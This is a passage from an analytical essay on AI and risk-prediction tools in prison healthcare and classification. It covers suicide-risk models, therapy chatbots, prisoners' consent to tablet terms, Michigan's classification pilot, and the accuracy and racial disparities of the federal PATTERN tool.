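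The Texas figures come from the agency that built the tool. If they are right, about 7% of prisoners account for half of all self-harm, which would be useful to know. However, the agency counts incidents, so a few people who harm themselves repeatedly could account for many of them. These are also the people staff are most likely to know about already.

*Predicting inmate suicidal behavior with an interpretable ensemble machine learning approach* (Akhtar, Yaseen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher figure, 98.6% accuracy. The researchers used old survey data on 353 people in American prison drug treatment and held back a fifth of it, about 71 people, for testing, so 98.6% amounts to one mistake. Some versions of the model also used answers about suicidal thoughts, which makes the task easier. A trade article, Puolakka's *Artificial Intelligence in Prison Healthcare*, presents the study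 as Australian and New Zealand research, which could easily mislead prison officials about where the model has been tried.

A large review from outside custody is discouraging. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Between 6% and 17% of the people the algorithms flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The reviewers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed.

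Their advice especially suits prisoners on ACCT, the scheme English prisons use to monitor people they think are at risk of self-harm. In *Assessing the predictability of self-harm in a high-risk adult prisoner population*, 29.1% of the people on the scheme harmed themselves within six months, and none of the existing risk assessment tools predicted well enough who would. When self-harm is that common and that hard to predict, it makes more sense to help everyone on the scheme than to rank them by risk.

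Outside custody, a weak prediction can still be useful if the response is inexpensive and humane. In Johnson County, Kansas, a model identified people at high risk of returning to jail so that a mental health team could contact them. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports a field trial in which this outreach worked best for those at highest risk. A false positive there meant an unnecessary offer of help, but a false positive from a suicide model in prison can have much worse consequences.

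### Diagnosis, note-taking and translation

Keith Ivens chairs the board of the National Commission on Correctional Health Care (NCCHC), which sets voluntary standards for American prisons and jails. In *AI in Correctional Health Care*, he lists transcription, translation and better tracking of chronic disease among the things AI could do for prison medicine, but he reports no results from custody.

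AI for remote diagnosis analyzes images or measurements that staff collect on site. A nurse might photograph a diabetic prisoner's retina, and software would check the picture for damage before a specialist elsewhere saw it. This could spare the patient a journey in shackles. Puolakka describes how prisoners in Finland's "smart prisons" can already contact the clinic digitally, though they use this to message a nurse rather than to get a diagnosis.

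The evidence on diagnosis cited here comes from outside custody and is mixed. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* notes that language models now do very well on medical knowledge tests, but it cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In a prison, even a correct diagnosis is useless if no officer is free to drive the patient to the specialist the software recommends.

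Note-taking software records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts a medical note for the clinician to correct. A nurse who types less can see more patients. But prison consultations often aren't private. Comer (2025), in *Care of Patients Who Are Incarcerated*, points out that an officer is typically in the room or posted outside the door. The software might attribute an officer's remark to the patient, and a patient who already holds back in front of an officer may say even less when recorded.

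The argument for machine translation is stronger in detention than in most hospitals, because the alternative may be a cellmate or an officer who speaks the language. A patient may not want either of them to hear about an infection or a sexual assault. Software can keep that private, but if it drops a "not" from a sentence about chest pain, the patient and the nurse may not notice. A qualified interpreter on the telephone is safer for discussing an allergy or consent to surgery.

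### Therapy chatbots

A therapy chatbot uses a language model to hold a conversation based on methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It is available at night, when prison psychologists are off duty.

The most impressive claim about a therapy chatbot in custody concerns Echo, which some American prisons reportedly use. Das Neves reports in *From containment to transformation* that an eight-month study found 28% fewer infractions among prisoners who used Echo at least four times a week. Das Neves runs a company that sells prison technology, doesn't say how many prisoners took part, and offers his sources only on request. Even if the study is sound, Echo may not have caused the difference. Prisoners who choose to talk to a therapy program four times a week are probably trying to change already, and those in trouble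 may have lost the tablets they would need to use it regularly. A prison shouldn't base a purchase on the 28% figure until the full study is available.

Privacy could affect the outcome of chatbot therapy more than the quality of the conversation does. Therapy depends on people saying things they would not tell a guard. If the prison can read the transcripts, a sensible prisoner will discuss only safe subjects, and the chatbot will be unable to help with the problems they leave out.

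### When a health warning reaches officers

Prison doctors and nurses face dual loyalty, a conflict between their duty to the patient and their duty to the institution holding the patient. A prisoner who tells a nurse that he feels hopeless wants help, while the prison wants to know whether he is a danger to himself or others. The nurse has to decide what to tell the officers, and she might say only that someone should check on him every 15 minutes.

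When an AI system sends a daily risk list to the wing, officers learn about everyone on it, and the clinician no longer decides whether to tell them about a particular patient. In Texas, prisoners who work as peer support coaches also know who is on the list, and one of them told Moss that many of the men he visits are "already on our risk tool". Their visits may do a lot of good, perhaps more than a psychologist with 200 patients could. Still, a prisoner may not want a neighbour to know that software has flagged him as a suicide risk, and others could use the knowledge to bully him.

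Warnings of a health crisis can also come from security systems. LeoTech advertises that its call-monitoring software looks for statements about self-harm, expressions of despair and "goodbye" conversations with family. An investigator then hears about the crisis before any clinician does. The company says the alerts help prisons send in mental health teams, which would be the right response. But an investigator who listens to a man's private call to his mother also hears the rest of it, and may care more about a debt the man mentioned than about his state of mind.

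Officers do need some health information, because they are the ones on the wing at night and can't prevent a suicide if nobody tells them who is at risk. They need to know what to do for that person, but they seldom need to know why.

### A suicide flag that leads to an empty cell

Suppose a prison runs a model over its medical notes every night. A man tells a nurse that he has been thinking about death since his daughter stopped writing. He has no plan to kill himself. The nurse writes this down and books him an appointment with a psychologist for nine days later. That night the model adds his name to the suicide-risk list, and in the morning a lieutenant moves him to an isolation cell and takes his clothes.

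The prison and the model are invented, but the response is real. In *Surviving Suicide Watch in a Missouri Prison*, Handlang (2026) describes months with no blanket and only a padded smock that rubbed her skin raw. *Mississippi Prisoners Begged for Help. They Died in Solitary Instead* (Corpuz, 2026) reports that an investigation found at least 47 suicides in solitary confinement, and that prisoners' pleas for mental health care had led to isolation and punishment. Neither account involves AI, but software that finds more people at risk would put more of them in these conditions.

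If the model performed as well as the one in the Midwestern jails, about 95 of every 100 people isolated because of its predictions would not have attempted suicide in the next 90 days. The other five might be safer for a night or two, since a bare cell removes most means of suicide, but isolation may also make their condition worse.

When the man comes back to the wing, he tells the next nurse that he is fine. His neighbours, who saw him go, say the same. This effect on disclosure is a prediction, which the jail studies did not measure. It is a fairly safe one, though, because Kheibari and colleagues note that people may hold back about their mental health at booking, before any software has led to their being punished for speaking.

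The prison's records then become misleading. Fewer notes mention suicide, so the model flags fewer people, and a manager may conclude that the wing is getting healthier. If isolation drives some flagged people to harm themselves, the model will look more accurate than it is, because its warnings helped cause the self-harm it predicted. If close observation prevents attempts, correct warnings will look like false alarms. Once staff act on the warnings, the prison therefore can't judge the model by its accuracy alone.

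A model that uses outside health records, like the one in the jails, avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on what the man says. But someone still has to talk to him after the model flags him, and he will have the same reason to lie.

The prison could keep the model and change what happens after it flags someone. The flag would go to a clinician, who would see the man that day and could bring his appointment forward, ask a peer coach to visit or arrange for someone to sit with him. Only a clinician who had examined him could put him in a bare cell, and for as short a time as possible. A prison with no clinician on duty at night isn't ready to use the model unless it has one on call or staff who can stay with him until morning.

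### Safeguards from medicine

Prison medicine had rules about most of these dangers before AI, partly because of past abuses. Under the Nelson Mandela Rules, only health professionals may make clinical decisions, and prison staff may not overrule or ignore those decisions. Medical information must stay confidential unless that would create a real and imminent threat to the patient or others. Health staff may not take part in disciplinary punishment. Applied to AI, these rules would keep a lieutenant from acting alone on a suicide-risk score and bar the prison from feeding therapy transcripts into call-monitoring software.

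NCCHC's *Nonemergency Health Care Requests*, a 2014 answer about an earlier edition of its standards, comes close to giving patients a right to see a clinician. It says staff should triage requests within 24 hours and that any request describing a symptom requires a face-to-face encounter with a health professional. Under that rule, Jayel's machine could hand out ibuprofen for a sore back, but the patient would still be entitled to see a nurse. The machine would save less staff time than Jayel hopes, but the nurse would catch the occasional kidney infection that first seemed to be a sore back.

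The correctional health profession is still working out its position on AI. Ivens wrote in spring 2026 that the NCCHC's board would examine the technology over the coming year. The board could adapt NCCHC's *Telehealth in Correctional Facilities* (2025), which supports remote care when it is clinically appropriate and protects patients' autonomy and confidentiality. A session at the commission's October 2026 conference, *AI and Predictive Analytics in Corrections*, stressed clinician oversight and transparency, but these are not binding requirements.

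California Correctional Health Care Services, the state's prison health service, sets rules for generative AI in its *Health Care Department Operations Manual*. Under the policy, which took effect on 18 March 2026, licensed health staff must check any clinical use, such as diagnostic support or note-taking. A qualified person must make the final decision whenever the output would directly affect someone. Staff may not connect a tool to the health records system until the chief information officer and, where applicable, a chief medical officer have assessed the risk and approved it.

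The policy also requires a non-AI process to be available wherever the AI could harm a person. This is close to an opt-out, but the policy doesn't give patients a right to ask for the alternative or require anyone to tell them it exists. It has no specific rule on whether custody officers may see what a tool produces. Because the policy covers generative AI, it might not apply to a conventional suicide-risk score.

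Local validation means testing a tool on the people it will be used on. A prison could do this for a suicide model by keeping its scores out of decisions, except in emergencies, and later comparing them with what happened, as in the trial suggested for Aida. The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Ryland and colleagues screened 542 men and recorded only 17 who harmed themselves. They estimated that the screen caught 35% of cases, but with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 64%. A county jail with 200 beds would wait years for a clear answer. Small jails would have to pool their results, and a state health department or the NCCHC would be better placed to organise that than the company selling the model.

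## Whether consent means anything in custody

The five views differ widely on how much a prisoner's agreement matters. The research rules require it, the Council of Europe's drafters mostly decline to rely on it, and people who put security first think monitoring can go ahead without it. Part of the disagreement is about words. Someone who says that prisoners "can't really consent" may mean any of four problems, each with a different remedy: the prison threatens them, tempts them, gives them a bad deal or leaves them no alternative.

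### Threats, temptations, bad bargains and no alternative

In *Against Risk-Benefit Review of Prisoner Research*, the philosopher Eric Chwang (2010) roughly defines coercion as one person credibly threatening another with harm for refusing, and the other agreeing at least partly to avoid that harm. An officer who tells a new arrival to talk to the interview chatbot or go to isolation is coercing him, and the remedy is to remove the threat.

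An offer is an undue inducement when it leads someone to overvalue it and judge badly, for instance by ignoring a serious long-term risk for a few days away from the cell block. A large reward alone doesn't make an offer undue. In Chwang's example, a game show contestant chooses between a car and a goat, and the choice of the car is valid even though no reasonable person would pick the goat.

The malaria experiments at Stateville prison are a hard case. McDermott, of the UC Davis School of Medicine, writes that 487 men responded to a call for 200 volunteers, and that participants eventually left prison two years earlier, on average, than men who hadn't taken part. A man could rationally accept malaria in exchange for two years of freedom, so on Chwang's definition even that reward may not have been undue, provided he knew the risks. The consent forms listed no risks, though the doctors apparently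 told the men about the main danger.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, but both sides can still gain from it. Chwang's example is a sweatshop worker who would be worse off without the job. Similarly, a prisoner might gladly exchange recordings of his voice for a free language course, even if the company made far more from the recordings than the course cost. The remedy is a fairer bargain. In *Developing an ethical framework for the recruitment of people who inject drugs* (2024), 3 of 21 incarcerated men raised a similar concern, though no AI product had prompted it. They saw both their low prison pay and the prison's access to their information without their input as signs of an exploitative system.

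Finally, a person may agree because there is no acceptable alternative. Scholars disagree about whether this is coercion. Under the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from 1979, coercion requires an overt threat. But *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword* points out that Alan Wertheimer, a leading theorist of coercion and exploitation, also counts as coercion some choices in which the only reasonable option is to submit. According to *Ethics of health research with prisoners in Canada*, Canada's research rules define undue influence by the effect of an unequal power relationship on consent, which could cover almost anything a prison asks of a prisoner. The remedy is to provide another option, whether or not the situation is called coercion.

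### A tablet with one set of terms

Suppose a woman in a state prison receives a tablet. She can't message her daughter unless she agrees to terms under which the company will store her messages and calls, software will analyse them and investigators may search the results. She is a competent adult, and nobody has lied to her. She reads all the terms, explains them correctly to her cellmate and taps "I agree".

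A woman in prison who accepts AI analysis of her messages so that she can talk to her daughter is not showing poor judgement, so this isn't undue inducement, but it may be exploitation. *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports a former prisoner's account that a message cost 50 cents where prison jobs paid about 18 to 21 cents an hour. One message therefore cost more than two hours' wages, not counting the value of the data. Making messages free would improve the bargain, but she would still have no choice about the analysis.

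Whether a prisoner is being coerced into using a tablet depends on what she had before. If she can still phone and write home as before, the tablet is an extra and the company has made her an offer. If the prison removed the telephones when the tablets arrived, refusing leaves her worse off than she was, which is much closer to a threat. Eiger and colleagues report that kiosks have almost wholly replaced wall telephones in prisons over the past decade, and that tablets are now being added. A prison can therefore make a voluntary service compulsory, without changing its terms, by withdrawing whatever people used before.

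### Whether prisoners can consent at all

In 1976 the National Commission concluded that prisons lacked the conditions for "a sufficiently high degree of voluntariness and openness". In effect, the commission overruled the prisoners then taking part in research, nearly all of whom considered themselves volunteers and wanted the research to continue.

The philosopher Carl Cohen objected to this kind of reasoning in 1978, and Chwang later developed the objection against the Institute of Medicine's proposal to review prisoner research much as boards review research on children. Children can't weigh risks, so adults must do it for them, but most prisoners are competent adults. Prison leaves them few options in daily life, yet a surgeon still needs a prisoner's consent to operate, and nobody thinks those limits make the consent invalid. A study also gives prisoners another option. *Ethical inclusion*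 (2023) describes people in custody or residential treatment who valued a research interview partly because it was one of the few things they could choose to do.

Chwang accepts that some prisoners may wrongly believe they will suffer for refusing. Their consent would then be invalid because they are misinformed, and the researcher should correct the mistake. But rejecting a competent prisoner's consent regardless of what he knows or wants treats him like a child.

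The criminologist Keramet Reiter told Evans (2017), in *Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns*, that coercion is possible whenever people's basic needs are unmet, however much a trial might help them. Someone worried about survival, clothes or hygiene products is in no position to refuse whoever offers them. The psychiatrist Paul Christopher replied that bad conditions are a separate problem from research ethics, since the researcher threatens nobody. His co-author Charles Lidz agreed, saying in The Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically?* that what matters is whether the researcher treats the person as a full human being, and that this doesn't depend on whether the prison system is legitimate.

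That defence works reasonably well for a visiting researcher, who didn't create the prison's bad clinic. None of these writers was discussing AI, and the defence works badly there, because a prison that offers a chatbot in place of a nurse also decides how many nurses to employ and so shares responsibility for the shortage.

Chwang's comparison with surgery also fails for the tablet, because a prisoner who refuses an operation keeps his phone calls and his prison job, while the woman who refuses the tablet's terms loses contact with her daughter. If prisoners are competent adults, as Chwang argues, a prison has a strong reason to respect their refusals. But their agreement may still justify little when refusing would cut them off from their families.

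The argument that people in custody are competent to consent doesn't apply to those who lack capacity, such as many residents of locked dementia units. The University of Southampton guidance reports disagreement among its contributors about whether research should ever include prisoners who can't consent. Those who would allow it in narrow circumstances suggested getting permission from a relative or guardian with no role in the person's custody, and never from prison staff. Under the same rule, dementia unit staff who want a camera in a resident's bedroom could not consent to it on the resident's behalf.

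### What prisoners say about joining research

Christopher, Lidz and their colleagues interviewed 55 prisoners who had joined clinical trials on subjects such as addiction and depression. None reported coercion, according to Evans, and 43 specifically said there had been none. But 46 of the 55 (84%) had enrolled because they had few alternatives in custody or were dissatisfied with the prison's treatment. Nearly a quarter had felt desperate, very scared or extremely worried about what would happen if their illness went untreated.

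*Prisoner participation in psychiatric-related research* found that, of 70 participants in six American studies, none felt they had been threatened into enrolling, one felt pressured and two felt exploited.

Christopher was surprised to find pressure against taking part. Relatives, friends or other prisoners had discouraged 17 of the 55 from joining, and 16 had overheard officers disparaging the study. Six worried that medical staff would treat them worse for joining. A refusal in prison can therefore be as unfree as an agreement. If officers mock a therapy chatbot, or prisoners on the wing decide that only informers use it, low uptake will be poor evidence of whether prisoners want it.

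These studies have a large gap because they included only people who had agreed to join a study. Lidz acknowledged the bias, and said that only about 15 of the 800 to 900 interviews his team had done over the years were with people who had refused. The trials in the 55-person study were also unusually careful. Several boards had vetted them, and most prisoners described being told, sometimes repeatedly, that they could decline without any effect on their time in custody. The findings suggest that prisoners can feel free to choose when outsiders run the project and refusing carries no penalty, but few prison AI systems meet either condition.

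Some prisoners set conditions before they consent. *Perceptions of persons deprived of liberty regarding tuberculosis vaccine research* (2025) reports on focus groups with 91 people in seven Brazilian prisons. Some insisted that the decision was theirs because it was their health. One man said he would take a trial vaccine only "if it were for everyone", because testing it only on prisoners would make him a guinea pig. Another said he would join if the consent form made the researchers responsible for anything serious that went wrong. Similarly, before asking anyone to use an AI system, a prison could tell them whether people outside prison use it and who is responsible for its mistakes.

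### Consent to prison technology

In April 2026 Eiger, who also led the catalogue of prison technology, published a study with a different team about how people experience such devices. The researchers held four focus groups and five interviews, each lasting about an hour, with 12 former prisoners and five relatives in the Puget Sound region of Washington State. All 17 had used messaging services from JPay or Securus. The team did not speak to current prisoners, to avoid putting them at risk.

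One former prisoner told Eiger and colleagues, "You give consent by being there," explaining that anyone who wants a phone call, an email or music is taken to have consented. Another asked, "When it's the only option, what else do I do?" Several had stopped objecting because complaints changed nothing. One used the term "technology Stockholm syndrome" for the gratitude people came to feel for a service that treated them badly. Another was still careful about what they searched for online after release.

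This resignation is a problem for any prison that treats heavy tablet use, or a lack of complaints, as evidence that prisoners accept its terms. But seventeen people from one region can't show how common it is. The team recruited through advocacy groups and participants' own contacts, which may have favoured critics, and didn't interview officials or companies. It also asked about devices people use, leaving out cameras and other systems that prisons use on them.

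In another study, *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (July 2026), Savage, Nava and colleagues asked former prisoners what they would build if they could choose. They mailed a paper survey with ten open questions to men who had been through California's parole process, and 31 completed it. The respondents had served a median of 17 years. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in the state's prisons.

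The team didn't pay the men, in case money pressured those who were poor, whereas Eiger's team paid $35 an hour. The Southampton guidance rejects blanket bans on payment but warns that a sum considered modest outside prison can be an undue inducement inside. Earning $35 would take more than 160 hours at the prison wages Eiger's participant described.

The men wanted help with parole hearings. They suggested practice hearings with other prisoners, explanations in Spanish for their families, and an app to store their certificates. Some wanted AI to sort their achievements under the headings the parole board uses. One thought a commissioner who went against the AI's assessment would then have to "clearly articulate why". So these men did not object to AI as such, and some wanted it to influence decisions, provided it worked from evidence they had supplied.

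Even a tool like this could become hard to refuse. Savage and colleagues warn that if AI teaches people to speak the board's language, the board may come to expect it. A man who declined the app would then look unprepared. They propose giving the tools to families, perhaps as browser add-ons, mainly because this avoids prison approval. Families would also be able to uninstall the software. All 31 respondents were men from one state, most of them Hispanic, and nobody has tested whether the tools would help.

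### What could stand in for consent

Lidz calls informed consent an important ritual because it expresses respect for the person, but he thinks nobody should assume it protects research subjects. If he is right, people in custody need other safeguards even when they sincerely agree to the use of AI, and they need them more when the system is compulsory.

An institution should first have to show that a system needs to be compulsory. There is a good security case for compulsory call monitoring. Everyone has to be classified, but a member of staff can do the interview, so using a chatbot for it need not be compulsory.

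| Substitute | Optional system, such as a therapy chatbot | Compulsory system, such as call monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Human alternative without penalty | Essential, because it makes the choice real | Not available |
| Notice | Essential, because nobody can choose without it | Necessary, but gives no control |
| Independent approval | Useful where the risks are serious | Essential, because no one affected can refuse |
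| Prisoner representatives | Can negotiate better terms | Can vote on approval, but can't consent for others |
| Limits on data | Protect people who agreed without foreseeing later uses | Essential, because they protect people who never agreed |

A human alternative has to be close to equivalent, because a two-week wait for a nurse would penalise people for refusing the chatbot. How people are asked for consent also matters. The plan for a Covid-19 study, *Determining the Prevalence and Incidence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Prisons in England*, kept prison staff out of the consent process. An independent tester dealt with participants, fellow prisoners trained as peer mentors could answer questions, and the information sheet stated that refusing would not affect care or parole. A prison could use the same process for an AI tutor. The Southampton guidance also suggests renewing consent during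 long projects, which would suit software that changes as it is updated.

People in custody can be told about every kind of system, but telling them achieves little on its own. A prisoner who knows that software analyses his calls can watch what he says, but can't do much else. Eiger and colleagues want prisons to tell people whether a message was censored and why, and to invite public comment on contracts before choosing a company. Neither measure would require a prison to publish the words its software searches for.

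Independent approval is the main substitute for prisoners' choice when a system is compulsory. Chwang would object, rightly, that a favourable balance of risks and benefits can't make coerced consent valid. But prisons claim that cell searches are justified without prisoners' consent, and an independent body can test the same claim about software, as long as it has the power to refuse approval. Chwang's complaint about treating adults as children applies more strongly to a body that blocks a low-risk tool prisoners are free to refuse.

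Prisoners' representatives can't waive other prisoners' privacy. Most prisoners might vote for cameras in isolation cells that they never expect to occupy. Representatives are better suited to negotiating prices, how long a company keeps recordings and who may hear them. Elected representatives have a stronger claim to speak for the wing, but powerful prisoners may control the vote and the prison can transfer anyone who makes trouble. Elections would hardly work in a jail where people stay for a few days. Former prisoners appointed as representatives can object more safely, but only if the warden doesn't pick them. A large prison could use both, with outside organisations nominating the former prisoners.

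Limits on data reduce the harm a forced agreement can do. The prison could delete calls that raise no concern after a fixed period, and keep therapy transcripts away from investigators and the parole board. It could also split up the tablet's terms. Security may justify analysing the woman's calls without her consent, but it doesn't justify letting the company use her voice to develop products. She could refuse that use without endangering anyone, and still message her daughter.

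## Whether the tools are accurate for the people they judge

On 1 December 2026 Michigan began testing a new system for assigning security levels in some of its men's prisons. Consent can't protect prisoners here, because a prison has to put everyone it holds somewhere, so they depend on the system to place them correctly. The state's corrections department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30% better, but has not explained how it got that figure.

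### What Michigan is testing

The pilot started on schedule, according to Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026). Michigan has four ordinary security levels (I, II, IV and V). Under the Michigan Administrative Code's *Section R. 791.4401*, classification is "not a punitive or disciplinary sanction", but it may feel like one to prisoners at the higher levels, who move around less and may miss out on vocational training and college courses.

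Outdated information can also keep people in prison longer. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan advocacy group, told Daily Press about a young man who missed parole because the prison had listed him as a gang member. A reassessment showed that he had left the gang years before, and he was then able to join a programme and go home. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), advice from American computing researchers to the Justice Department, states that infractions from years ago do not predict misconduct in prison.

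The new system might help people like him because it can take account of changes as they happen, whereas Michigan currently updates the information in its classifications on a schedule. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, a product page from the non-profit that helped Michigan build the system, advertises software that prompts a review when someone's behaviour changes, finds prisoners who may be ready for a lower level, and logs every case in which staff override a score. The page describes what Recidiviz offers to any state, and Cartwright points out that Michigan's announcement does not explain whether staff can override the new classifications, what information goes into them or how the department will check for bias.

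Michigan's system may not be AI. Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, describes it as a rules-based algorithm, and Recidiviz says it does not use AI to classify prisoners. The federal definition would still cover the system if its rules were derived from old prison records. Michigan's reference to "historical data" suggests they were but does not confirm it.

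Recidiviz says it evaluates its AI models for fairness across groups before using them and monitors them afterwards. If the Michigan system isn't AI, that promise may not cover it, even though a prisoner in the wrong cell has the same problem whether or not the system is called AI.

### What "30% better" could mean

Suppose a prison holds 1,000 people, and 50 of them will be violent in the next year. Its tool flags 35 of those 50, but it also flags 190 of the 950 who will not be violent. Of the 225 people flagged, 35, or about one in six, are flagged correctly.

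The tool flags 70% of the violent prisoners and correctly does not flag 80% of the others, which is not especially bad. Most of its flags are still wrong because the others outnumber the violent prisoners 19 to 1, so even a moderate error rate among them produces more false flags than there are violent prisoners.

Now suppose the prison buys a tool that is "30% better". The phrase could mean at least two things (all the numbers are invented):

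| Tool | Violent prisoners flagged | Violent prisoners missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 35 | 15 | 190 | 16% |
| New tool, 30% fewer false alarms | 35 | 15 | 133 | 21% |
| New tool, 30% more violent prisoners caught | About 45 | About 5 | 190 | 19% |

About one flag in five is correct in both cases, but different people benefit. If the tool raises fewer false alarms, 57 prisoners avoid a stricter wing they didn't need. If it instead identifies more of the violent prisoners, staff and other prisoners get some protection from about ten more of them, but no fewer prisoners go to the stricter wing. Michigan could also have calculated its figure another way.

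Daily Press describes the aim as reducing the risk of violence itself by 30%, a much bigger claim than the one in the state's announcement. A better forecast reduces violence only if staff act on it effectively.

Real violence may also be rarer than in the example. The Michigan figures that CBS News reports for 2025 add up to 882 recorded assaults on staff and prisoners, in a system of about 32,000 people. If a different person committed each one, that is about 28 attackers per 1,000 prisoners. With the old tool's error rates, only about one flag in eleven would then be right. (Repeat attackers would make the share lower still, and assaults that nobody recorded would make it higher.)

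As with the suicide models, whether a rate of one in six or one in eleven is good enough depends on what happens to the person flagged. Either rate is a poor basis for taking away someone's education for a year, unless the old method was worse.

The number of flags also depends partly on how high a score officials require before it counts, and the supply of beds can influence that choice. Michigan has announced 870 more high-security beds since January, according to WHMI, and a department with high-security cells to fill has less reason to limit the number of flags. A shortage of beds can do similar damage. In Nebraska, the research centre NCJR (2024) found that officials kept people at higher security levels than their risk assessments indicated because there were no free beds at lower levels, a problem that even a perfectly accurate score would not have solved. This cut them off from programmes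 and may have delayed their release.

### Why a prison can't simply count who misbehaved

Two problems complicate the obvious test of a tool, which is to wait a year and see whether the people it flagged have been violent.

Prisons record only the misconduct that officers see. A shove that goes unrecorded in a crowded dormitory can lead to a disciplinary charge on a high-security wing if officers are watching. If a tool's score put the person on that wing, the charge will count as evidence that the score was right. Crampton's account of Michigan suggests a further distortion. In prisons that mix security levels, he says, staff may treat everyone as if they belonged at the higher ones.

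The other difficulty, which also affects suicide models, is that acting on a prediction can change what happens next. A stricter wing may give a dangerous man few chances to fight, so the prediction that he would be violent looks wrong. It may also surround a peaceful man with violent neighbours until he starts fighting too.

A tool's accuracy is hard to check when the custody level it helps set may also affect how prisoners behave. In New Mexico, a mandatory rule sent some prisoners who scored at Level II to the stricter Level III. ISR's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* reports that they misbehaved about as often as the prisoners who scored at Level II and stayed there. The University of New Mexico researchers concluded that the state was over-supervising them. That is probably right, since the rule moved people regardless of what the tool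 predicted. But if Level III suppresses misconduct, it may have hidden that these prisoners were somewhat riskier than the ones who stayed at Level II.

Researchers can separate a tool's accuracy from the effects of the security levels it assigns. Long (2020), who tested a misconduct tool on records of 32,433 people admitted to Ohio prisons, also examined how security levels affected behaviour. A state can compare prisoners who scored just above and just below the cutoff between two levels, since they are nearly the same apart from their placement. It can also calculate scores for a few months without showing them to anyone. Michigan's pilot will be much less informative if the state starts using the new scores to move people before doing this.

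Tools also have to be tested on the outcome they are used to predict. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* notes that research on COMPAS has concentrated on whether it predicts reoffending after release, not misconduct in custody. A jail that uses COMPAS to assign housing can't rely on those results.

Some states have their tools tested on how well they predict misconduct in prison. ISR's *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* tested New Mexico's tools this way and recommended ways to make them more accurate. Minnesota introduced a fully automated misconduct score in June 2024, and *Advancing the Prediction of Prison Misconduct* (2025) tested it on the first 8,631 people scored. If you pick one prisoner who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, the tool gave the first a higher score about 84% of the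 time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The result is impressive, but it concerns misconduct in general, and violence is rarer and usually harder to predict.

### PATTERN, the federal tool

The best public evidence on any American prison tool concerns PATTERN, which estimates whether a federal prisoner will reoffend after release. This evidence shows how much a good evaluation can reveal, but it can't show that Michigan's system works, because PATTERN doesn't predict behaviour in prison.

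PATTERN adds up points for things like age, criminal history, misconduct and completed programmes. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. The total puts a person in one of four risk categories. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release from prison for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who stay in the two lower-risk categories earn another five days.

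The latest official review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Its two outside consultants calculated risk scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, then checked who returned to federal custody or was arrested again within three years. Because they calculated the scores afterwards, the scores could not have changed anyone's treatment, which avoids the worst problem with testing a tool already in use.

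PATTERN ranks people fairly well, with AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 at the last assessment before release. When it rated men medium or high risk, the rating was correct 68% of the time for reoffending in general but only 32% of the time for violent reoffending. Of the roughly 16,000 men in the higher-risk group for violence, nearly 11,000 were not arrested for a violent offence in the next three years. The lower-risk ratings for violence were correct much more often, since 92% of the men in that group had no such arrest.

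PATTERN missed 30% of the men who reoffended but 64% of the women. Results from a trial in men's prisons, such as Michigan's, therefore can't be assumed to apply to everyone.

The review also breaks down the men's general score by race and ethnicity:

| Group | Higher-risk ratings that were right | Men who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk rating | Men who reoffended but had a lower-risk rating |
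|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 66% | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 83% | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 67% | 12% | 37% |

Among men who did not reoffend, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have been labeled higher-risk. This alone doesn't prove that the score treats Black men wrongly, because groups can differ in their criminal records and in how often they reoffend. But the consultants also found that Black men were over six percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and that this gap had grown since the previous review. So the general score overstates Black men's risk, and it understates the risk of Native American men by about 12 percentage points.

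The violence score, however, understated Black men's risk. They were nearly five percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offence. Yet among men with no violent arrest, 47% of Black men had been given a higher-risk rating, compared with 29% of white men. Lowering Black men's scores would shrink that gap but understate their risk even more.

If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect tool to have the same share of correct flags, the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed cases for both. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most for each decision. It is better to do this before the results come in, because a vendor who chooses afterwards can usually find one measure on which the product looks fair.

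The recorded rates are open to doubt because PATTERN's main outcome is arrest. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of PATTERN's "correct" predictions reflect differences in policing. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions instead. That measure would exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but policing would still affect who ends up in court.

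People may also object to the information a score uses, even if the score is accurate. PATTERN gives points for education status. The Computing Community Consortium thinks information about a defendant's education, family or job may help in recommending support but should never justify detention or stricter supervision. Someone who accepts that would object to counting education in the score even if it made the score more accurate.

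The required reviews have been useful. The first found errors in how the tool was scored and coded, and the department rebuilt it. The 2024 review found that the Bureau of Prisons counts people on the waiting list for high school equivalency classes as enrolled, but the tool's developers had not. The bureau is therefore using a slightly different tool from the one the consultants tested.

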